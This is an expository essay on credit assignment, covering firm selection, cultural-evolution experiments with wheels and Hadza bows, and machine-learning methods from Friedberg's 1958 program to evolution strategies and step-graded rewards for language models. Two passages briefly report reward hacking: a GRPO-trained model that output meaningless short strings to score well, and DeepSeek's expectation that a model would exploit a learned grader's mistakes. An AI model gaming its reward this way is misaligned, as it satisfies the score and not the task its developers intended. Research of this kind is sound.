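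Sidney Winter objected that selection can build on a firm's success only if the firm keeps doing the same thing and others can copy it. Alchian's example simply assumes that the travellers stay on their roads. A manager who doesn't know which practice earned the profit may drop it next year, and a rival won't know what to imitate. Winter added that selection has little force where competition is weak. These objections count against Alchian's confidence that markets will spread the best practices. They don't count against his claim that managers don't know which practices work, which Winter's own objection relies on.

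### One bit for a bankrupt firm

Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, agrees with Winter about copying. Corporations vary and undergo selection, but they cannot replicate themselves as bacteria do, and a division that a company spins off may be nothing like its parent. Gwern argues that if corporations could replicate like bacteria, the descendants of a few very well-run companies would have taken over every industry by now.

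The same essay gives an extreme example of a single score for many parts. A business makes millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, where to rent and what to advertise, and the only feedback it gets on all of them is one bit of information, whether it goes bankrupt. The cause of a bankruptcy could be the wrong accountant, too little research, a new regulation or a war.

Whether a firm survives or fails gives at most one bit of information about its decisions. If exactly one of 1,000 decisions was fatal, each firm's fate could at best halve the list of possibilities, so identifying the decision would take ten firms even with perfectly planned comparisons. If each decision was equally likely to have helped or hurt, independently of the others, sorting them would take at least 1,000 firms. Real firms differ in unplanned ways and are also affected by luck, so the numbers needed would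 be far larger.

Gwern sees no general solution except to let many firms act differently, so that good decisions gradually become more common among the survivors. This is slow and expensive, and it works only if the survivors' practices carry over reliably. Most firms also watch sales and costs, which Gwern treats as a lower level of feedback that is faster but less trustworthy than the threat of bankruptcy.

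### The wheel experiment

People can reason about causes instead of relying on the score alone. Anthropologists disagree about how much such reasoning has mattered for technologies such as bows and kayaks. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people developed them through superior causal reasoning, while the cultural niche hypothesis is that each generation kept small improvements it often didn't understand.

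Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the second idea with students in Lille and published the results in 2019. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins, which improves as the weights move closer to the axle, and on its centre of mass, which gives it a better start when above and to the right of the axle. These conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

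The researchers put the students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. In a separate test afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

- On the last trial, average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. This cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the best possible speed was about 154.
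- The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

The wheels improved, but the students' understanding of them did not. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted the finding about understanding. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that the test offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. A student who guessed among all three would score 3.3 on average, and one who guessed between the two wheels would score 5, so a score of 4.5 is hard to interpret. Every generation had the extra option, so it cannot by itself explain why scores stayed flat, but it encourages wrong guesses, which could hide a small improvement.

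Osiurak's group rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster, while scores on the original ten pairs rose only slightly. Each participant also wrote down a theory of what makes the wheel fast, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed in design, because participants practise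 building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

They may be right, but a good theory could result from a fast wheel rather than cause it. Someone who inherits two fast arrangements can describe what they have in common without knowing why it works. The researchers also stopped recruiting once new participants no longer changed how their results compared with the earlier experiments, which makes the agreement between the three somewhat less impressive. All three found that wheels improve along a chain, but whether understanding also improves depends on how the researchers measure it.

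### What Hadza bow makers know

Students working with an unfamiliar wheel are also in a very different position from craftsmen whose food depends on their tools. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers about trade-offs in bow design and compared their answers with findings from experiments and engineering research.

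The bow makers understood some of the reasons their bows work. In GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Boyd says that complex technologies can evolve "with only partial causal understanding". Harris adds that the makers were more likely to understand the causes behind some key aspects of the equipment than others. As Harris and his colleagues acknowledge, this fits the cultural niche hypothesis but does not refute its rival. Interviews with living makers cannot establish what earlier makers knew, because someone may have worked out why a feature helps, and later generations may have kept the feature but forgotten the reason.

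Boyd, who also worked on the Lille experiment, does not deny that people reason about their tools. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply to an earlier article by Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud. They object that the article neglects the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from one another.

Even in Lille, causal reasoning probably contributed a good deal to the improvement. The wheel has 20,736 possible arrangements, and a chain of five students tried 25 of them. Rather than choosing at random, they tended to build wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or up and to the right, where it helps. Olivier Morin, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that the students avoided changes that would have reduced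 both acceleration and speed. A person with a rough idea of the physics can dismiss thousands of arrangements without building them, which partly makes up for never seeing the results of alternatives.

But the same ideas can keep people from finding out that they are wrong. In 14 further chains, the Lille students also passed on a written theory. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six received a theory that covered both things that matter, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. The wheels improved about as fast as before. Students who had inherited the idea that weights should be close to the axle built mostly balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an off-centre wheel could do. They did better on test questions about the spread of the weights and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who had inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. With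 only two things to understand, the gain and the loss cancelled out. Derex and his colleagues doubt that this would happen with a bow, where a better understanding of one dimension would hardly make up for a worse understanding of all the others.

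## Credit assignment in machine learning, from 1958

The Lille students could rule out thousands of wheels without building them because they had some idea of how wheels roll. A computer program that starts with no information about its task has only its scores to learn from, and the programmer has to decide how each score will change the program's parts. A well-known early program of this kind did worse than guessing.

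### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 Richard Friedberg proposed that a computer could gradually improve its own program. A learning procedure would try many programs and, for each location in the program, choose the instruction that had appeared most often in successful runs. The Harvard Crimson reported that he simulated this on an IBM 704, using a "teacher", a "learner" and an imaginary computer named "Herman".

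Herman ran programs of 64 instructions on tiny tasks, such as reading two bits and storing a 1 only if both were 1. The teacher judged the result of the whole program, and the learner used that judgement to credit the instruction in each location. An instruction that did nothing therefore got as much credit for a success as one that contributed to it. The learner stored all the credit information, and Herman just ran the instructions it was given.

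The machine solved some extremely simple problems. But Marvin Minsky, who surveyed the field of artificial intelligence in 1961, estimated that it took about 1,000 times longer than chance would. Friedberg also had doubts, and told the Crimson, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about".

Minsky attributed part of the failure to the learner changing only one instruction at a time. A bad program therefore led to many more that were almost identical to it, whereas a random search starts afresh each time. Success records are also a poor guide when instructions work only in combination. Suppose X followed by Y solves the task and so does P followed by Q, but X followed by Q and P followed by Y both fail. If all four pairs are equally common, each instruction has a success rate of 50%, so the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

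In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the machine and compared it with versions that had no scoring. They concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky disagreed, because the improved machine was still slightly worse than chance and its gains could have come from making the search more random. Both could be right about the results, since the versions without scoring may also have been worse than chance, and beating them would then show little.

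Friedberg and colleagues had clearer success when they divided problems into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty. If each of two independent tasks takes 300,000 random attempts, solving both in the same attempt takes about 90 billion attempts, while solving one, keeping the solution and then solving the other takes about 600,000.

### A million decisions and one result

Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in the same 1961 survey. His example was a program that makes a million internal decisions during a game of chess and wins. The program could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but this works only if the decisions are largely independent, and a machine that makes such independent decisions can't solve hard problems. Minsky shared Allen Newell's doubt that a win, loss or draw contains enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time.

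Minsky's solution was to define success more locally. A chess program could get credit for reaching subgoals, and a trainer could set it a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last. He cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which compared its immediate evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead. The program treated the difference as an error, so it could learn from every move instead of once per game. The system that played therefore also held the credit information, which was only as good as its look-ahead.

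Someone has to know the right subgoals. Toffoli imagines an engineer who wants a genetic algorithm to design a camera. If the fitness function rewards only working cameras, it gives no guidance until one appears. If it rewards a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a suitable order, the search becomes much easier, but the engineer must already know a good deal about building cameras.

### Crediting rules, or sets of rules

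John Holland of the University of Michigan, who had invented genetic algorithms, wanted a system that could learn while in use. In the 1970s he developed classifier systems, which consist of many simple rules. When a rule's condition is met, it can post a message, which may trigger other rules, or take an action. In this Michigan approach, the program keeps a separate score for each rule, called its strength. Strong rules are more likely to act, and a genetic algorithm uses them as parents for new rules.

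The Pittsburgh approach dates from Stephen Smith's 1980 dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh. It treats a whole set of rules as one variant. The program tests each set, gives it one score and breeds the best sets. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares the Michigan approach to an organisation that promotes and fires its staff, and the Pittsburgh approach to customers who choose between companies.

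A Pittsburgh system doesn't need to divide the credit for a success among its rules, because the rules in a set succeed or fail together. The genetic algorithm therefore has information about which sets did well but not about which rules were responsible, and a useless rule can spread by hitchhiking with useful ones. Exchanging rules between sets can separate the useless rule from the useful ones, as the cross did for the yeast mutations.

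A Michigan system has to divide the credit among its rules, and the rules that made a success possible often acted long before it. Holland's method was the bucket brigade, named after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. In a simplified version, each rule that acts gives a tenth of its strength to the rule whose message triggered it, and the last rule to act receives the reward.

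Suppose rule 1 triggers rule 2, rule 2 triggers rule 3, and rule 3 receives a reward of 20. All three start with a strength of 100. No other rule triggers rule 1, so the tenth of its strength that it gives up leaves the system. In the first run, rule 3 loses 10 and gains 20, while rules 1 and 2 each lose 10 and gain 10.

| Runs completed | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
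| 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| 10 | 107.0 | 126.4 | 165.1 |
| 50 | 188.8 | 196.6 | 199.5 |

Credit moves back by one rule per run, and all three strengths eventually approach 200, where each rule gains as much as it loses. The program that runs the system stores the strengths, so they are part of the system and persist while it is in use. Each transfer involves only two neighbouring rules and requires no knowledge of the whole chain, but credit takes many runs to reach the early rules in a long chain.

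The bucket brigade also rewards parasites, which are rules that trigger a useful rule without contributing anything. Suppose rule P responds to the same situation as rule 1 and posts the same message. Rule 2 would act just as well without P, but the program splits the 20 units of strength that rule 2 passes back between rule 1 and P. Each receives 10 per run and settles at a strength of 100, which is half of rule 1's previous strength. A competing rule with a strength of 150 could then displace rule 1, even if the competing rule leads to a smaller reward. The genetic algorithm may also choose P as a parent, since it selects rules by strength.

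Stewart Wilson's system XCS, published in 1995, changed what strength measures. Each rule has a prediction of the reward that will follow its action, and the genetic algorithm favours rules with accurate predictions over rules with high ones. The program adjusts each prediction towards the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next situation's value. It doesn't divide a fixed reward among the rules, so a duplicate like P doesn't halve rule 1's prediction.

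XCS also deals with rules that apply too widely. Suppose a rule recommends an action that earns 100 in one situation and nothing in another, where a different action would earn 30. The rule earns 50 on average, so under the older scheme it could beat the correct rule, whose strength is 30, in the second situation. In XCS, the broad rule's prediction of 50 is wrong by 50 every time, while the correct rule's prediction of 30 is always right, so the genetic algorithm prefers the correct rule.

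Eric Baum kept the idea of an economy but blamed the parasites on badly defined property rights. In his Hayek system, developed in the late 1990s, small programs bid at auction for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner and controls the task until it sells to the next winner, or collects the reward if the task ends. The programs cannot create money. A parasite that buys the task for 20 and changes nothing has no improvement to sell, so even the smallest running cost will bankrupt it. Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that such an economy learned to solve almost all randomly generated block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight blocks.

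### Backpropagation

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was designed to do, which was to pass credit back along a chain. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. It uses calculus to work out how much a slight change in each weight would change a neural network's error.

Take a network with just two weights, which multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then multiplies the result by $w_2$. Let the input be 2, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. The intermediate result is 6 and the output is 3. If the correct output is 5, the squared error is 4. The training program works backwards from the error:

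1. The error changes by 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit of output, so a larger output would reduce it.
2. The output changes by 6 per unit of $w_2$, so the error changes by −4 × 6 = −24 per unit of $w_2$.
3. The output changes by 0.5 per unit of the intermediate result, which changes by 2 per unit of $w_1$. The error therefore changes by −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4 per unit of $w_1$.

These two numbers make up the gradient, and the program raises each weight by a small amount proportional to its number. A single example therefore gives each weight its own credit. In a large network, working backwards takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, whether there are a thousand weights or a billion. No selection process in this report extracts nearly as much from one score. The method works only because the program has the network's full formula and a score that changes smoothly with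 the output.

The training program calculates the credit information, −24 and −4. The network does not use these numbers when it computes 2 × 3 × 0.5. The program uses them to change the weights and can then discard them. It normally does not calculate them when someone uses the finished network.

The gradient also doesn't measure how much the error would rise if a part were removed. Setting either weight to zero makes the output 0 and raises the error from 4 to 25, yet one weight gets six times as much credit as the other. The gradient also doesn't predict the effect of a large change. Raising $w_2$ by 0.01 reduces the error by about 0.24, as expected, but raising it by 1 makes the output 9 and increases the error to 16. If the output were exactly 5, the gradient would be zero for both weights, even though removing either would raise the error to 25. The covariance in Price's equation is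 likewise zero for a part that every organism has.

### Twelve wins at Pong

A game of Pong doesn't provide a smooth score. The network chooses whether to move the paddle up or down, and the game doesn't provide a correct answer with which to compare each choice. In 1992 Ronald Williams described a family of methods called REINFORCE that can learn from such results. They are the basis of policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a network's choices. For each choice, the training program changes the weights by

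$$\text{learning rate} \times (R - b) \times \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. The last term is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the chosen action $a$ more probable. Backpropagation can calculate this direction exactly, but whether to move forwards or backwards along it depends on the result of the game.

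Andrej Karpathy illustrated the problem in a 2016 blog post with a network that plays 100 games of Pong, makes 200 decisions in each, and wins 12. The program encourages all 2,400 decisions from the games it won and discourages all 17,600 from the games it lost. If the network returned the ball perfectly at decision 50 in a lost game and missed it at decision 150, the program discourages both decisions. Karpathy argues that a good return still gets more encouragement than a bad move over many games, because it makes winning slightly more likely.

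The number of games this takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose moving up at a certain moment gives a 13% chance of winning and moving down gives 11%, and the network chooses each move half the time. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so the average rewards are −0.74 and −0.78. On average, the program discourages both moves, but it discourages moving down slightly more. Since the probabilities of choosing each move must add up to 100%, the probability of moving up rises.

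In this example, the average push towards moving up is 0.01 per game, while the push in a single game is about 0.5 in either direction. The average takes about 10,000 games to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. Subtracting the average reward of −0.76 as a baseline reduces this to about 4,200 games. The same moment must also recur in every game. *The Credit Assignment Problem* notes that policy gradient methods appear to need the same situations repeatedly for the noise to cancel out.

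The network receives none of this information while it plays. Its input is the screen, and the training program records its choices and attaches the result to them afterwards.

### The cost of learning from total scores

The noise in Pong comes from other decisions in the same game, and the number of runs needed to average it out can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a system has $n$ parts, and raising any part by 1 raises the total score by 1. In every run, the training program shifts each part by +1 or −1 at random. Let $s_i$ be the shift of part $i$, and $T$ the resulting change in the total score, which is the sum of all the shifts.

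To credit part $i$, the program multiplies the total by the part's own shift:

$$T s_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} s_i s_j$$

The 1 is the part's true effect, since $s_i$ times itself is always 1. The sum is noise from the other $n - 1$ parts. Each term in it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}$. With $R$ runs, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(n-1)/R}$. Setting the signal of 1 equal to two standard errors gives

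$$R = 4(n-1)$$

This is 396 runs for 100 parts and 39,996 for 10,000 parts, and it would be about 28 billion for a network with 7 billion weights.

A program that could choose its shifts would do better. With 100 parts and no other noise, it could measure every effect exactly in 101 runs, by running the unchanged system once and then changing one part at a time. The advantage of random shifts is that each calculation uses only the total and one part's own shift. A part could do its own calculation if it received the total after every run and could store the data from enough runs.

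Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a closely related result for neural networks. They assume that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights, and they draw the shifts from a normal distribution. With $d$ weights and $N$ random sets of shifts, the squared error of the estimated gradient is on average

$$\frac{d+1}{N} \times \text{the squared length of the true gradient}$$

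Shifts of ±1 would give $d-1$ here. A normally distributed shift varies in size as well as direction, and this adds 2.

But a system can improve long before anyone knows which parts help. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 parts, and in a single run 55 parts happen to shift up by 1 and 45 shift down by 1. The total is 10 higher than usual, so the program credits every shift and moves each part by 0.1 in the direction it shifted. This is the wrong direction for 45 of the parts, but the total still rises by 55 × 0.1 − 45 × 0.1 = 1. If the total had been lower than usual, the program would have moved every part against its shift, and the total would again have risen. As long as the effects add up, the score can rise at every step even though the credit for a single part is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

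### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies work in this way. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them from the 1960s onwards, and in 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to neural networks that played games. The training program makes $N$ copies of a network and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It then scores the copies and moves the original weights according to

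$$\text{change in weights} = \text{learning rate} \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$ and $Z_i$ is its score relative to the others. The program needs no formula for the network and no gradient.

Most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not work for large language models, which have billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried them with only 30 copies of the model per round. They tested the method on Countdown, a task where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compares each output with others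 in its group.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

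Across the seven models Qiu and colleagues tested, evolution strategies improved accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. All methods had the same number of training evaluations. The researchers searched for good PPO and GRPO settings on each model but used one fixed group of settings for evolution strategies. They tested only one arithmetic puzzle and small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about which method would work best for the largest current systems.

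In another experiment they rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well. It stopped doing this when the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. They did not see this behaviour with evolution strategies, even without the penalty. They attribute the difference to evolution strategies favouring weights that still score well when changed slightly, whereas scoring well with meaningless symbols may depend on precise weights.

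This training lasted 1,000 rounds of 30 copies each, or 30,000 variants. By the earlier calculation, reliably crediting each weight would take about 28 billion variants. The training program therefore could not have determined what each weight contributed, but the models still improved.

An update can help because the effects of small changes roughly add up, but this doesn't explain why updates based on 30 copies work so well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on only a few directions in the space of possible weights. In 2021, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that they could adjust just 200 numbers, spread over a language model's weights by a random projection, and reach 90% of the performance of full training on one task. If the score depends on only $k$ directions, errors in the other directions don't affect it. For the error that does affect the score, the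 factor of $d + 1$ in Kaya and Hashemi's formula becomes $k + 1$. With 200 directions and 30 copies, the squared error in one round would be about seven times the squared signal. Each update would still be noisy, but the errors could average out over hundreds of rounds.

Qiu and colleagues also point to where the randomness enters. PPO and GRPO choose each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, so a long answer contains thousands of random choices. In the team's evolution strategies, each copy always picks the most probable token, so the only randomness is in the weights, and one draw of noise determines the whole answer. They suggest that averaging over many slightly different networks also smooths out sudden jumps in the score. They present these as hypotheses and say that direct evidence for the smoothing explanation is still missing.

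### Populations of a million

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, instead used as many as 1,048,576 copies. (Thirty is small even compared with the largest population in Salimans's experiments, which they give as 1,440 and Qiu and colleagues give as 10,000.) Their method, EGGROLL, saves memory and time by giving the noise a simple structure. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary noise takes nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL can draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all. The noise for each weight is then the product of the numbers for its row and column.

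The computers that evaluate the copies exchange only the scores. Each computer can regenerate every copy's noise from a known starting number, so the training program can match each copy's shifts to its score. A copy never receives its own score as an input.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with weights stored as 8-bit integers. It reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network they trained with backpropagation. Because the networks also differ, these results don't isolate the effect of the training method. They describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on Countdown, a more modest claim than Qiu's.

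They found that training from scratch needs large populations, which fits the idea that fine-tuning is a special case. A trained model may already contain most of what a task requires, leaving only a few useful directions to find.

Their mathematical analysis shows that if the noise per weight shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights, the average update approaches the true gradient as networks get larger. With too much noise, the update can grow without limit, even for some simple, smooth scores. But the analysis covers the average over all possible copies and does not establish how many copies the program must test. Kaya and Hashemi's formula shows that a small sample remains very noisy.

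EGGROLL's noise adds only about 0.1% extra variance for a table with 4,096 rows and columns, but it creates a new way for credit to go to the wrong part. Take a table with two rows and two columns, and suppose the score depends only on the product of three of its weights, all currently zero. The fourth weight doesn't affect the score, so with ordinary noise it would get no credit on average. In EGGROLL's simplest version, however, the product of all four shifts is a perfect square and so never negative. The fourth shift is therefore positive whenever the product of the first three is, and the fourth weight gets credit as a hitchhiker.

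Kaya and Hashemi show that such errors disappear if the score contains no interactions of more than two weights, and otherwise shrink as the noise gets smaller or more complex. They also construct a score with a clear peak that EGGROLL's average update moves away from. That example requires large noise, and they don't claim it describes real language models.

Kaya and Hashemi also found a more efficient way to establish a normal score. The released version of EGGROLL tests each set of shifts twice, once as drawn and once with every sign reversed, and uses the difference between the two scores. Their alternative, LOO-ROLL, tests each set once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. This frees half the runs to test new shifts. They compared the two methods for equal training time in 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights. LOO-ROLL was significantly better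 in 11 and significantly worse in none. On a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-weight model scored 14.1 percentage points higher with LOO-ROLL than with EGGROLL.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Policy gradient methods remain the usual choice for training reasoning models, and they assign credit in two stages. GRPO, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first gives every token in an output the same advantage. Backpropagation then calculates how each weight should change to make those tokens more or less probable. This calculation is precise, and different tokens affect the weights differently, but it takes the advantage as given. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, backpropagation therefore calculates how to make the detour more likely too.

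An output of 10,000 tokens has as many parts as the example that needed 39,996 runs. That figure doesn't apply directly to tokens, because they are not independent and differ from one output to the next, but it may help explain why a group of 16 outputs is far too small to show which tokens helped. As with the weights, training can still work because the errors partly cancel over many questions.

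PPO can give different tokens different credit. Its second network estimates, at each point in the output, how good the final result is likely to be, and a token gets credit for raising that estimate. These estimates have errors of their own, which the next section covers. Qiu and colleagues describe assigning credit to individual tokens as difficult and cite research suggesting that it may not help.

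Another option is to grade each step of the reasoning. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions. They reported in 2023 that the solution this grader ranked best out of 1,860 was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers. The experiment used the graders to select among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

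Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of feedback in 2022, using simpler mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with less work for the people supplying it. But models trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The researchers needed feedback on steps, or a grader that imitated it, to get the steps right.

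DeepSeek's researchers tried step-by-step grading while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave it up. They found it hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also expected a model trained against a learned grader to exploit the grader's mistakes.

A grader of this sort judges whether a step is correct, so even a perfect one would not measure contribution, because a correct step can be useless, such as calculating a quantity the solution never needs. To measure contribution, the training program can have the model continue from different points in the same solution. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed before a certain step and 14 of 16 succeed after it, the step has raised the model's chance of success from 50% to about 88%. A true but useless statement would leave the chance unchanged. The measurement takes 32 extra continuations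 per step, and it applies only to that model at that stage of training, since a stronger model might have solved the problem without the step.

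## The internal signals that selection builds, from the 1990s

A training program can test a step in a mathematical solution by restarting from that point, but an animal cannot replay its life to find out whether eating a berry helped. The number of descendants it leaves comes too late to guide it, so it decides whether to eat the next berry by immediate signals such as hunger and taste.

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides generalised this point, describing organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" in a passage that Gwern quotes. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped earlier animals to reproduce, such as a liking for sweet food. Animals act on the mechanisms they inherit, and natural selection cannot adjust an individual animal's behaviour to its current situation. The liking for sweetness spread when sweetness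 was a good proxy for nourishment, as in ripe fruit, but factories can now make food that is sweet without being nourishing.

Behaviour can still be flexible. A hungry person can devise an ingenious plan for a week's hunting, but did not choose the aim of getting food. It isn't obvious why selection would favour such aims, since someone who wanted only descendants, and planned well, ought to have more of them.

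### Too few children to learn from

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an individual who fully understands how the world works does best by wanting descendants and nothing else. Any explanation of our other desires therefore has to start from what individuals don't know.

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) starts from the fact that people have few children. In Robson's model, an individual repeatedly chooses between two sources of food without knowing how much each tends to yield. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. More food makes offspring arrive faster, so the individual could in principle count the offspring that followed each choice. But suppose one food raises a child's chance of survival from 50% to 60%, and a parent raises three children on each food. The better food then produces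 more survivors in only 44% of families, fewer in 25%, and the same number in the rest.

The same parent may make hundreds of trips for food and can see what each trip brings in. If it values food according to its usual effect on reproduction, it can learn from every trip. Economists call such a valuation a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the individual prefers. Robson describes the inherited utility function as replacing one individual's experience with that of many. The function is also compact, since an animal that might have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need only 100 numbers instead of a list of 4,950 correct choices.

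*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that, with the right utility function, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities leads to the evolutionary optimum, whatever the sources yield. Conversely, any rule that achieves this for all possible yields must choose as if it contained that utility function. An observer could infer the function from the animal's choices, even if nothing in its brain looked like a table of values.

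Robson also cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early to find out which was better, and came within 5% of the best possible result. In another experiment, people drew from four decks of cards, two of which lost money in the long run. Most people began to avoid the losing decks before they could say why, and their skin showed a stress response to those decks. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe had no such response and kept drawing from the losing decks even after they understood the problem. Later researchers found that healthy players understand the decks earlier than this account suggests, but the patients are still good evidence that knowing which option is better isn't enough to make someone choose it.

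Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary research, including work on specialised mental mechanisms and simple heuristics. An animal with a separate rule for each task might have no common scale for comparing food with safety. Robson's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single kind of problem.

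### What nature knows and what the individual knows

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the relevant information into two kinds. Some facts, such as that fatty food supplies energy, hold for thousands of generations. Selection can build these into tastes, which is all economists mean when they say nature "knows" something. Other facts are local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks, and only the individual can observe them. If the inherited utility function reflects the lasting facts and the individual adds the local ones, the choice can be as good as if one mind had both.

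Rayo and Robson give smell as an example. People are not born knowing about immune systems, but a partner whose immune system is compatible with theirs seems to smell better to them. In the model, the best utility function is the number of offspring plus a separate term for the individual's actions, and this term has more effect when nature's information is more precise relative to the individual's. The individual will therefore give up some expected offspring for more food. Rayo and Robson point out that birth rates fell as incomes rose, which is consistent with the model, though there are many other proposed explanations for the fall.

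Samuelson and Swinkels are more interested in mistakes. In their model an individual forms estimates of its chances but uses one rule of interpretation for every kind of evidence, so its estimates are too trusting in some situations and too sceptical in others. One of their cases is simple enough to work through. Suppose an animal finds food beside a dangerous rival:

- If it eats, its chance of survival is *p*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal judges *p* correctly.
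- If it leaves, its chance of survival is always 1/3. The animal's estimate of this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and has no connection with the truth.

Let survival be worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating be worth *y*. It eats if

$$p + y > \text{its estimate for leaving}$$

| Value of eating for its own sake (*y*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1/3 | 52.5% |
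| 2/3 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% |

An animal that cares only about survival (*y* = 0) survives no more often than one that always eats (*y* = 1). Survival is highest when *y* is 1/3. A small increase in *y* changes the decision only when the animal is almost indifferent. In those cases *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 − *y*, so it averages (1 − *y*)/2. When *y* is 0, this average is 1/2, which is higher than the 1/3 chance of survival from leaving, so increasing *y* helps. When *y* reaches 1/3, the average is also 1/3, and increasing *y* further would reduce survival. Perfect judgement would raise survival to 55.6%, so the taste for food recovers less than half of what the animal loses through its errors.

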